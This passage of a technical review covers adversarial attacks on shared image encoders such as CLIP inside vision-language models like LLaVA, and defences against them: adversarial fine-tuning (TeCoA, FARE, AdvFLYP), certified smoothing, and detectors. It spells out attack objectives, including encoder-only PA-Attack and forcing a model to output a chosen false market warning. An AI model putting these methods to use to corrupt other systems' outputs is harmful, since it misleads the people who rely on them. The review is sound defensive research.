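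Combining encoders forces the attacker to fool several at once. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used a more robust encoder only when MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary photographs and kept most of the second encoder's resistance to cloaks. This method works only if cloaked embeddings lie far from every face, so that MagFace has low confidence. Two users could get around it if one made their photographs match the other's, although Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect the company to overcome that too.

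An attacker who has all the encoders can target them with a single objective, as LowKey did with four, and lose only a little effectiveness on each. Combining encoders therefore protects best when at least one is unknown to the attacker and differs from the others in architecture and training. If the attacker can obtain every encoder, the defence needs an encoder whose embeddings change very little under attack.

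## Training the encoder to resist: CLIP inside vision-language models

An encoder whose embeddings barely move under attack would protect every product built on it, so hardening an encoder is most useful when many products share it. Vision-language models often share an encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that caption pictures and answer questions about them, both use the image encoder from the same public version of CLIP. Their developers joined it to different language models and kept the encoder frozen.

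Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust CLIP* that attacks can transfer between models that share this encoder. They altered photographs to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, and gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely the wording matches captions written by people, fell from 115.5 on the original photographs to 25.5 on the altered ones. When they altered photographs to attack LLaVA and gave them to OpenFlamingo, its score fell from 79.7 to 8.3. Each attack had been optimised through a different language model from the one it was tested on, so most of the damage probably came through the encoder.

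### Attacking only the encoder

A more recent attack leaves out the language model altogether. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, assume an attacker who has the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model. For each patch j of the picture, let v_j be the original patch token and v'_j the altered one. The attack raises

Σ_j w_j · ( cos(v'_j, p_j) − cos(v'_j, v_j) )

where p_j is the token at the same position in a prototype, the average embedding of a group of similar photographs. The attack therefore pushes each token away from its original value and towards the prototype. The attacker sorts 3,000 photographs into 20 groups and uses the prototype least similar to the picture. Mei and colleagues found that without a prototype the attack concentrates on a few tokens and may leave much of the picture's content recognisable.

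The weight w_j is larger for patches that contribute more to the encoder's class token. These weights change as the picture changes, so the attacker takes 50 gradient steps, recomputes the weights and takes another 100.

The table shows LLaVA's scores at a budget of 2/255. The first two columns are captioning datasets, scored by CIDEr, and the last two are question-answering datasets, scored by accuracy. AttackVLM-ii and VEAttack are earlier encoder-only attacks. The last row comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who attacked the whole model using the correct captions and answers. Both teams tested 500 pictures per dataset.

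| Attack on LLaVA | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 |
| AttackVLM-ii, on the class token | 41.3 | 30.2 | 19.7 | 55.1 |
| VEAttack, on the patch tokens | 10.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 42.9 |
| PA-Attack | 6.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 33.9 |
| Output-level, whole model | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

For captions, the attacker gained little from access to the language model. Most of the improvement over AttackVLM-ii came from attacking the patch tokens, which LLaVA passes to its language model. The prototype and the weights added less, though they helped more with questions than with captions.

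On VQAv2, however, PA-Attack left almost half of the original accuracy, while the output-level attack left almost none. Raising the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy under PA-Attack only from 33.9 to 31.9. The language model can probably guess many of the remaining correct answers. Mei and colleagues give the example of a zebra's colour, which a language model can name without a usable picture. An attacker with access to the whole model can search for a perturbation that makes even such an answer wrong.

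They also attacked two newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, at 8/255. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 57.0% and InternVL2's fell from 62.5% to 43.4%. These drops are smaller than LLaVA's, but LLaVA was tested on different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more robust.

### What the attacker saves

The encoder is usually a small part of a vision-language model. In the four models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Computing gradients through the encoder alone therefore takes much less time and memory. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. Memory use, measured on two of the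 models, fell from 44–47% of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor to 13–16%.

The time comparison covers only one model, and whole-model attacks can succeed. Schlarmann and colleagues forced LLaVA to output a chosen sentence on all 150 pictures they tried at 4/255, using 500 steps per picture. The 100 seconds is also for one attempt, and most targeted attempts on Qwen2.5-VL failed.

In the targeted attack, Zini and colleagues altered each picture over 50 steps to move its embedding towards that of a randomly chosen second picture. The vision-language model then described the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description matched the second picture. The table gives success rates over 1,000 pairs, averaged over four runs.

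| Budget | Granite-Vision | FastVLM | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (about 13/255) | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 (about 26/255) | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 (51/255) | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

If the embeddings had matched exactly, each model would have described the altered picture the same way as the second one. The low success rates suggest that the matches were often poor or that the attack matched the wrong vector. The second explanation is plausible for Phi-3.5-Vision, where a larger budget didn't help. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to the layers of each model, and they don't report how closely the embeddings matched.

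The untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description in at least 93% of cases on every model, even at the smallest budget. This figure lacks a control. Random noise of the same size might also change some descriptions, and the judge might count two acceptable descriptions of the same picture as different. All the budgets are also far larger than those in the LLaVA tests, so the results are weak evidence about barely visible changes.

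### TeCoA: class names as the guide

In 2023, Mao and colleagues applied adversarial training, the usual way to harden a classifier, to CLIP's image encoder. Their method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), leaves the text encoder unchanged and uses it to turn each ImageNet class name into an embedding, using a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

Let s_k be the cosine similarity between the embedding of a picture z and the text embedding for class k. If y is the correct class, the loss is

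−log( exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k) )

For each training picture, PGD searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises this loss most. The training step then adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. This moves the embeddings of perturbed dog pictures closer to the embedding of the text "a photo of a dog" and further from those of the texts for other classes.

This training is close to ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, although the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes it as a shift from classifying pictures correctly to keeping them aligned with text. As with ImageBind, the fixed text embeddings act as the weights of a linear head, and the loss is the usual classification loss. Because those weights come from CLIP's text encoder, a user can change the class names without further training.

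Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. First, its training uses only the ImageNet names, so it can distort an embedding's relation to any other text. Second, its loss depends on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. The embeddings (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same cosine similarity to every text, so they give the same loss. But LLaVA uses embeddings without scaling them to a standard length, so a vector ten times as long is a very different input for its language model.

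TeCoA's results also depend heavily on the training settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) recounts that Mao and colleagues trained for ten epochs with two PGD steps per picture, and that Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with two epochs and ten steps. With the same small CLIP encoder and a budget of 1/255, the new settings raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 54.6% to 70.3%, and accuracy under attack from 35.8% to 53.2%. Average accuracy under attack on other datasets stayed at 38.2%.

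### FARE: the old embedding as the target

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a second method, fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings (FARE), which uses neither class names nor text. Let f₀ be the original encoder and f the one being trained. For each training picture x, the loss is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² over all z within the budget around x

PGD searches for the perturbed picture z whose embedding under the encoder being trained lies furthest from f₀(x), the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. Training then reduces that distance. FARE needs no labels because the original encoder can produce the target f₀(x) for any picture.

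The same formula explains why existing heads can stay in place. The unaltered picture x is itself within the budget, so the loss can't be smaller than ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖². If L(x) equals D², then

- the new embedding of the clean picture lies within D of the old one;
- the new embedding of any perturbed version also lies within D of the old one; and
- by the triangle inequality, no perturbation moves the new embedding by more than 2D.

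A head trained on the old encoder therefore receives nearly the same embedding as before. By the margin bound, a linear head keeps its old decision on every perturbed version of x if D is smaller than the distance from f₀(x) to the nearest decision boundary. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's label-free training (2022) also brought the embeddings of altered and unaltered pictures closer together, but it did not use the old embeddings as targets.

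Schlarmann and colleagues prove a related result for classification by text. For any text embedding t,

| cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t) | ≤ 2 · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

so a small change in the embedding can only slightly change its similarity to any text, including texts that nobody used in training.

These guarantees hold only where the loss is small, and training makes it small only on pictures like those in the training set. They also cover only the vector used in the loss. FARE's loss uses the class token, but LLaVA takes all the tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so the evidence that the old components still work in LLaVA is experimental. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including every token in the loss and saw no improvement, so the class token seems to be enough in practice.

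They trained on ImageNet for two epochs, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the original CLIP. With each method, they trained one encoder at a budget of 2/255 and another at 4/255, then put the encoders into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without changing anything else.

### Hardened encoders under output-level attacks

The main tests attacked the complete vision-language model. In the captioning tests, the attacker knew the reference captions and lowered the model's probability of producing them. In the question-answering tests, the attacker did the same with the correct answers and also tried to force particular wrong ones. The table gives LLaVA's scores.

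| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
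| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Both methods made LLaVA much more robust. FARE's clearest advantage is on unaltered pictures, which fits its aim of preserving the original embeddings. Across four datasets, the version trained at 4/255 scored 9.8 points higher than TeCoA on unaltered pictures, but only 2.3 points higher under attack at 4/255. On VQAv2 under attack, the two were about equal. Even the best encoder lost more than half of its caption score under attack at 4/255, so these models are still far from secure.

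These figures depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In a separate test on OpenFlamingo, an older attack at 2/255 left FARE with a COCO score of 67.9. The combination of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used for their main results reduced it to 30.4, so testing with the older attack alone would have made FARE look more than twice as robust.

Forcing a particular sentence was much harder than spoiling a caption. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output each of six sentences, including a false warning about financial markets, for 25 pictures. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at both budgets. With the encoders trained at 4/255, none succeeded, even after 10,000 steps. They conclude that such attacks are "no longer possible", which is too strong. If the true success rate were 2%, all 150 attempts would fail in about one experiment in 20, and a better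 attack might succeed more often.

Hardening the encoder also defeated perturbations already made for the original CLIP. On COCO pictures altered to attack LLaVA with the original encoder, LLaVA with FARE scored between 105.3 and 115.5, close to its normal level. As with face cloaks, a perturbation fixed in advance fails more easily than one computed for the new encoder.

### Hardened encoders under embedding-level attacks

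Schlarmann and colleagues also measured the embeddings directly. They took 500 ImageNet pictures and used a 100-step attack at 4/255 to push each new embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. The table gives the average squared distances.

| Encoder | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
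| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

For FARE trained at 4/255, the squared distance under attack was about one eleventh of the original encoder's, so the distance itself was roughly a third as large. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE has the most stable embeddings. But the table reports the quantity that FARE's training minimises, on pictures from the dataset used for training. It is also a poor measure of TeCoA's stability, because TeCoA's embeddings were already far from the original ones without an attack, and the figures don't show how far the attack moved them from there.

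PA-Attack provides a test with a different objective. Mei and colleagues ran it against models with TeCoA and FARE encoders and report these scores:

| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 25.8 | 47.5 |
| Flickr30k captions | 15.1 | 30.7 |
| TextVQA | 10.6 | 14.1 |

With the original encoder in LLaVA, PA-Attack reduced the COCO score to between 4 and 6, so both defences clearly helped, and FARE helped more. Mei and colleagues instead emphasise that PA-Attack does more damage than VEAttack, which left scores of 43.9 with TeCoA and 51.1 with FARE. They don't state the budget or which versions of the encoders they used, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from other tests.

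If they used the same LLaVA model and one of their usual budgets, 2/255 or 4/255, the TeCoA result on COCO is surprising because it is below 30.3, the lowest COCO score that Schlarmann and colleagues' output-level attacks produced on LLaVA with TeCoA. An attacker with access to the whole model can do anything that an encoder-only attacker can, so those output-level attacks would have missed some of the most harmful perturbations, and Schlarmann and colleagues' figures would overstate TeCoA's robustness.

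These results are more encouraging than those for the hardened DINO encoder, which resisted almost no output-level attacks. The attack budget may explain part of the difference, since the DINO encoder faced attacks at twice its training budget, while the CLIP encoders often faced attacks no larger than those they were trained on.

### Changing the training data and the text

Newer methods mostly try to preserve more of what CLIP learned in its original training on pictures and captions from the web. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that TeCoA departs too far from that training by using a fixed list of classes. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues the original style of training, using perturbed versions of one million web pictures with their captions.

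In each batch, AdvFLYP computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, so each caption serves as a wrong answer for the other pictures. The set of wrong answers changes at every step. The attack alters all the pictures together to make the correct pairs harder to identify, and training adjusts the encoder to identify them despite the changes.

The full version adds two penalties. The first keeps the new encoder's embedding of a perturbed picture close to both its own embedding of the clean picture and the original encoder's embedding of the same perturbed picture. The second does the same for the probabilities the encoder gives to the captions in the batch.

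Xing and colleagues compared AdvFLYP with earlier methods that they retrained themselves, using a small CLIP encoder and a training budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR both extend TeCoA. PMG-AFT penalises predictions that depart from the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR uses text to guide the encoder's attention to the relevant parts of the picture. The table gives average accuracy on 14 classification datasets. All attacks were output-level, at 1/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

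| Method | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP improved on TeCoA both with and without an attack. Its penalty on embeddings mainly preserved accuracy on unaltered pictures, and its penalty on probabilities mainly improved robustness. Xing and colleagues also trained on ImageNet pictures with captions written by a language model, which worked better than earlier methods but worse than training on web data. This suggests that both the data and the training objective contributed to the improvement.

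Testing a defence against only one attack can be misleading. TGA-ZSR was more robust than the basic version of AdvFLYP against PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

FARE's weak result needs some caution, because FARE and TeCoA were about equally robust when Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same size of encoder at 1/255. Their average accuracies were 38.0% and 38.2% on a similar collection of datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps per training picture and Xing and colleagues used two, so FARE may depend more than TeCoA on strong attacks during training. The table covers only classification, so it doesn't show whether AdvFLYP would preserve LLaVA's captions as well as FARE does. AdvFLYP's objective, like TeCoA's, scales embeddings to a standard length before comparing them, so it leaves their original length free to change.

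Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, changed the text used in training. They first perturbed pictures from six ImageNet animal classes to lower their similarity to a single phrase, such as "a photo of a platypus". All of the perturbations lowered that score, but only 64.8% also lowered the similarity to richer descriptions of the animal, and only 28.6% lowered a more detailed score that compares parts of the picture with the descriptions. In the terms used here, each phrase defines a different head, and an output-level attack on one head often didn't carry over to the others.

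Their method, SAFT, uses a language model to write many descriptions of each class and discards those that don't fit the class well. During training, it perturbs each picture to lower its average similarity to the remaining descriptions. Zhang and colleagues report that SAFT improves average accuracy under attack by at least 3.85% over earlier methods on 15 datasets not used in training, and that it has the second-highest accuracy on unaltered pictures.

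SAFT averages over many descriptions of each class, but it still attacks only one direction per class. If every embedding has length 1, the average of the similarities v · t₁, v · t₂ and so on equals v · t̄, where t̄ is the average of the text embeddings. t̄ probably represents the class better than a single phrase does. An embedding-level objective like FARE's covers every direction, including those not represented in any description.

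*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an embedding may drift from the original, based on the picture and on how the text encoder responds around it.

### The price of hardening

Every hardened encoder lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures outside its training set. The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' averages over 13 classification datasets that neither method used in training. The attacks targeted the classifier's output, and the attacker knew the class names.

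| Encoder | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. TeCoA trained at 2/255 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered accuracy at identifying car models from 77.9% to 50.1%. FARE lowered car accuracy less, to 70.5%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 26.1% with TeCoA and to 25.4% with FARE. FARE trains the new embeddings to stay close to the old ones only on ImageNet's photographs, which look little like satellite images. A developer whose pictures differ from ImageNet's could add some to FARE's training set, since they need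 no labels, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not test this.

Hardening also made LLaVA more likely to be wrong about what a picture contains. On a test that asks whether an object is present, its score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 and 76.3 with the two versions of FARE, and to 75.9 and 72.2 with TeCoA.

The defender has to choose a budget before training, and a larger budget further reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training FARE at 4/255 instead of 2/255 raised average accuracy under 4/255 attacks from 20.5% to 32.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67.0% to 61.1%. An attacker can then use a larger budget than the model was trained for. AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, had an average accuracy of 38.4% over three kinds of attack at that budget, but only 21.7% at 2/255 and 5.9% at 4/255.

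Zini and colleagues' smallest perturbation budget was about 13/255, more than three times the largest that Schlarmann and colleagues used to test captions. Zini's group did not test any hardened encoders, so it is unclear how well TeCoA or FARE would protect against perturbations of that size.

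## Provable limits on how far an embedding can move

Researchers measured the robustness of hardened encoders by attacking them, so a better attack could always lower the measured robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a model's output by more than a stated amount. The margin bound for linear heads becomes a guarantee only with such a proof.

### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

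Randomized smoothing can provide certificates for almost any network. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classifies each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class. If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like those of the original, so the share of copies assigned to each class can't change much.

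Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it can change. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning class. After a perturbation of Euclidean length ε, that share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class must win as long as its share stays above one half, so the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. More noise extends the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations shorter than 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

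This certificate doesn't cover an encoder, because an encoder outputs a vector and almost every noisy copy of the input gives a different one, so there is no most common output to count. A developer could certify the encoder and one classifier together, but the result would apply only to that classifier. Anyone who built a different classifier on the same encoder would have to repeat the certification.

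### Two earlier certificates for other outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs for the noisy copies. It works with any output that has a suitable distance measure, including whole images and boxes around faces.

To certify this output, the defender finds a radius R such that the ball of radius R around it contains more than half of the noisy outputs even after the worst perturbation. By the formula above, if the perturbation has length σ, the ball must contain just over 84% of them before the attack. The smallest ball for the altered picture contains at least half of its noisy outputs, so it overlaps the first ball. The smallest ball's radius is at most R, so the output can move by at most 2R. In practice the guarantee is 3R, because the method only approximates the smallest ball.

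Kumar and Goldstein generally used 10,000 noisy copies to compute an output and a million to certify it, with fewer for some tasks. Each certificate took one to three minutes. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the boxes before and after perturbations of up to 0.5.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, certified embeddings directly. They averaged the embeddings of the noisy copies and proved that if every original embedding has length 1, the average g(x) satisfies

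‖g(x') − g(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖x' − x‖ / σ

With σ = 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 can therefore move the averaged embedding by at most 0.40. Pautov and colleagues applied this to a classifier that compares a picture with one prototype per class, the average embedding of a few examples. If c₁ is the closest prototype, the distance to the boundary with another prototype c_j is

( ‖c_j − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖² ) / ( 2 · ‖c_j − c₁‖ )

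Dividing the smallest of these distances by √(2/π)/σ gives the certified radius. The published method can overstate this radius because it squares the length in the denominator, which makes the result too large when the prototypes are less than 1 apart. It also considers only the two closest prototypes, although the boundary with a third can be nearer.

The defender can't compute g(x) exactly, so they estimate it from samples. On a small network, certifying one picture took about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. For 1.2% to 3.8% of pictures, the method could not separate the closest prototype from the next within its limit of 500,000 copies, so it gave no answer.

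### Feature-Space Smoothing

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also averages the embeddings of noisy copies, but it compares the average with the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture, so its guarantee is useful to developers who already have heads built on that encoder.

Let f be the original encoder, with embeddings of length 1, and f̂ the smoothed one. For a clean picture x, the Gaussian robustness score is

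S = ½ · ( 1 + average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x) )

If Φ⁻¹(S) > ε/σ, then for every x' within Euclidean distance ε of x,

cos( f̂(x'), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

The proof reuses the bound on the share of votes, which holds for the average over Gaussian noise of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Half of one plus the cosine is such a quantity, and the clean embedding f(x) takes the place of the winning class. The average of vectors of length 1 has length at most 1, so scaling it back up to length 1 can only raise a positive cosine.

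For example, suppose the noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean embedding, so S is 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed cosine is 0.75 after a perturbation of length 0.25 and 0.48 after one of length 0.5. With no perturbation, it equals the average cosine of 0.9, so an encoder that handles noise badly has a weak guarantee even before an attack.

Ordinary encoders handle noise badly, so Xia and colleagues added two small networks and left the encoder frozen. The first removes noise from the image before encoding, and the second corrects the embedding afterwards. Both learn, without labels, to bring the embedding of a noisy image close to that of the clean one. They trained a separate pair of networks for each encoder on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes. They tested each pair on other images from the same classes, which probably helped the results.

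The table shows the share of pictures whose perturbed embedding provably keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the clean one, for σ = 0.5 and perturbations of four lengths. Each estimate used 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

| Encoder | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP with added networks | 99.5% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
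| SigLIP 2 with added networks | 99.7% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| EVA-CLIP with added networks | 90.9% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0% |

Smoothing certifies very little without the added networks. When they were included, the average certified radius for CLIP was 0.455, which by the formula corresponds to a guaranteed cosine of about 0.89 before any attack and 0.72 at a perturbation length of 0.25.

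### From a cosine to a decision

A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 is weak, because it allows two embeddings of length 1 to be one unit apart. Whether a given distance matters depends on the classifier head. A guaranteed cosine of 0.9 allows a distance of at most 0.447. If the head has two class vectors 0.8 apart, the gap between their scores can change by at most 0.8 × 0.447 = 0.358, so the decision between these classes is guaranteed not to change only if the original gap is larger than that.

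Xia and colleagues derive a slightly better threshold from the fact that both embeddings have length 1. The gap then has to exceed 0.8 × √(1 − c²).

| Guaranteed cosine | Largest distance | Gap needed, simple bound | Gap needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 0.90 | 0.447 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| 0.75 | 0.707 | 0.566 | 0.529 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.693 |

These gaps are large for a classifier like CLIP's, whose class vectors are text embeddings of length 1. If two such vectors are 0.8 apart, their cosine similarity is 0.68. A picture whose embedding equalled its own class vector would have a gap of only 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and a guaranteed cosine of 0.9 would not protect even that picture. Protecting a picture with a gap of 0.05 would require a guaranteed cosine of 0.998.

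Xia and colleagues plot the score gaps for two tasks but don't list typical values. The gaps were small when the encoder had to pick the right caption for a photograph, because many captions fit almost equally well. They were much larger for a classifier trained on the 50 ImageNet classes. Because the caption gaps were small, certified accuracy on that task dropped quickly as the radius grew. With σ = 0.25 and the added networks, CLIP's fell from 45.2% at radius zero to 19.6% at 0.125 and 10.8% at 0.25, while SigLIP 2's fell from 60.1% to 27.3% and 20.6%.

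On ImageNet, the method did about as well as ordinary randomized smoothing. With CLIP and σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy was 72.6% at a length of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1, compared with 73.3% and 53.0% for ordinary smoothing. Xia and colleagues attribute the strong results to the larger gaps, but these can't be the whole explanation, because a certificate at length 1 requires Φ⁻¹(S) to exceed 2, and the embedding results imply that fewer than a tenth of the CLIP images reach that level. The trained head converts the embedding into another vector, and the certificate presumably applies to that vector. If so, the ImageNet figures don't show what guarantee the shared embedding provides for other heads.

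### How small the certified changes are

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, gives the conversion between Euclidean and per-pixel limits. A Euclidean radius r covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most r divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only about a third of one level out of 255. Covering a per-pixel budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1.

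The proven radius is smaller than the perturbations current attacks need to succeed. Xia and colleagues ran a strong gradient attack on the smoothed CLIP encoder with its added networks. The cosine stayed above 0.5 for every test picture with perturbations of length 1, for 58.2% at length 4 and for 5.4% at length 8. The ImageNet classifier still labelled about 86% of pictures correctly at length 16, but the attack was designed to move the embedding, and one aimed at the label might cause more errors.

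The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed encoder, so it doesn't protect a product that runs the original encoder. Xia and colleagues certified only the direction of the whole image's embedding, but LLaVA uses patch tokens, whose lengths matter as well as their directions.

Computing time is a further obstacle, though the noisy copies can run in parallel. For LLaVA, Xia and colleagues used 8 copies per picture instead of 10,000. Even that raised the time per picture from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and 64 copies took 4.04 seconds. An average over 8 copies is only a rough estimate of the smoothed embedding that the theorem applies to.

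The LLaVA results are therefore experimental. At a budget of 16/255, far outside any certificate, the strongest of three attacks reduced classification accuracy to 3.8% with the original encoder and 24.8% with FARE, the adversarially fine-tuned encoder. With smoothing and the added networks, accuracy with the original encoder was 87.2%. At 32/255, accuracy was 35.2% with the original encoder smoothed and 48.4% with FARE smoothed, so the two defences can work together. Xia and colleagues gave the attacks access to the encoder and the added networks but ran them in their original configurations. An adaptive attack that averages over many noisy copies might reduce accuracy further.

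### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can create a false sense of security. A certificate gives a distance within which the answer can't change, but doesn't show that the answer is right or that nobody has altered the picture. If an attacker makes a change larger than the certified radius, the altered picture can itself be certified for the wrong class. Their example is a classifier that always outputs the same class, which would certify every input but be useless. Likewise, an encoder that mapped every picture to one vector would have a perfect Gaussian robustness score.

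Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers don't have to respect the theorem's limits. Rotating a picture slightly can produce a large Euclidean change that a person would hardly notice. An attacker can even use certificates to see where searching is pointless, so the researchers recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

One reason to use certificates is that defences have failed against better attacks, as TGA-ZSR did against AutoAttack. Kumar and Goldstein note that a certificate's guarantee holds within its radius however much attacks improve, apart from a small, known chance of error in the sampling.

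A certificate can also be useful when nobody knows whether a picture has been altered. If the attacker's change is smaller than the radius certified at the received picture, the original lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would give both pictures the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's change is limited in this way. Their objection is strongest where the defender can't enforce that limit, as with pictures uploaded by strangers.

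They also accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other security measures. This risk is a reason to publish the radius, perturbation type and accuracy with any certificate, but it does not invalidate the proofs. For shared encoders, the small radius is currently the more serious problem. If the radius were larger, one label-free measurement of the encoder could serve many products, because each developer could combine the guaranteed cosine similarity with the score gaps of their own classifier head.

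## Detecting or cleaning perturbed inputs

A developer who can't retrain or smooth the encoder can protect it with a detector, which rejects images that look tampered with, or a cleaning step, which tries to undo the perturbation before the head produces its output. Neither changes the encoder's weights, so existing heads keep working.

### A detector built from text prompts

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* presents A4D, which uses CLIP to check pictures for attacks before they reach another classifier. Its developers found that perturbations too faint for people to notice still shift a picture's CLIP embedding, mostly in a similar direction, so attacked pictures gather in one region of the embedding space. As they raised the attack budget, the centre of the attacked embeddings moved steadily away from the centre of the clean ones.

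A simple detector could measure how close a picture is to that region. This worked fairly well but assumes that all attacks cause the same shift. A4D marks the region with text instead, since CLIP embeds captions in the same space as pictures. The developers chose ten prompts, including "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of 200 clean pictures to each prompt.
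2. Rescale each prompt's similarities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the ten similarities that varies most among the clean pictures (their first principal component).
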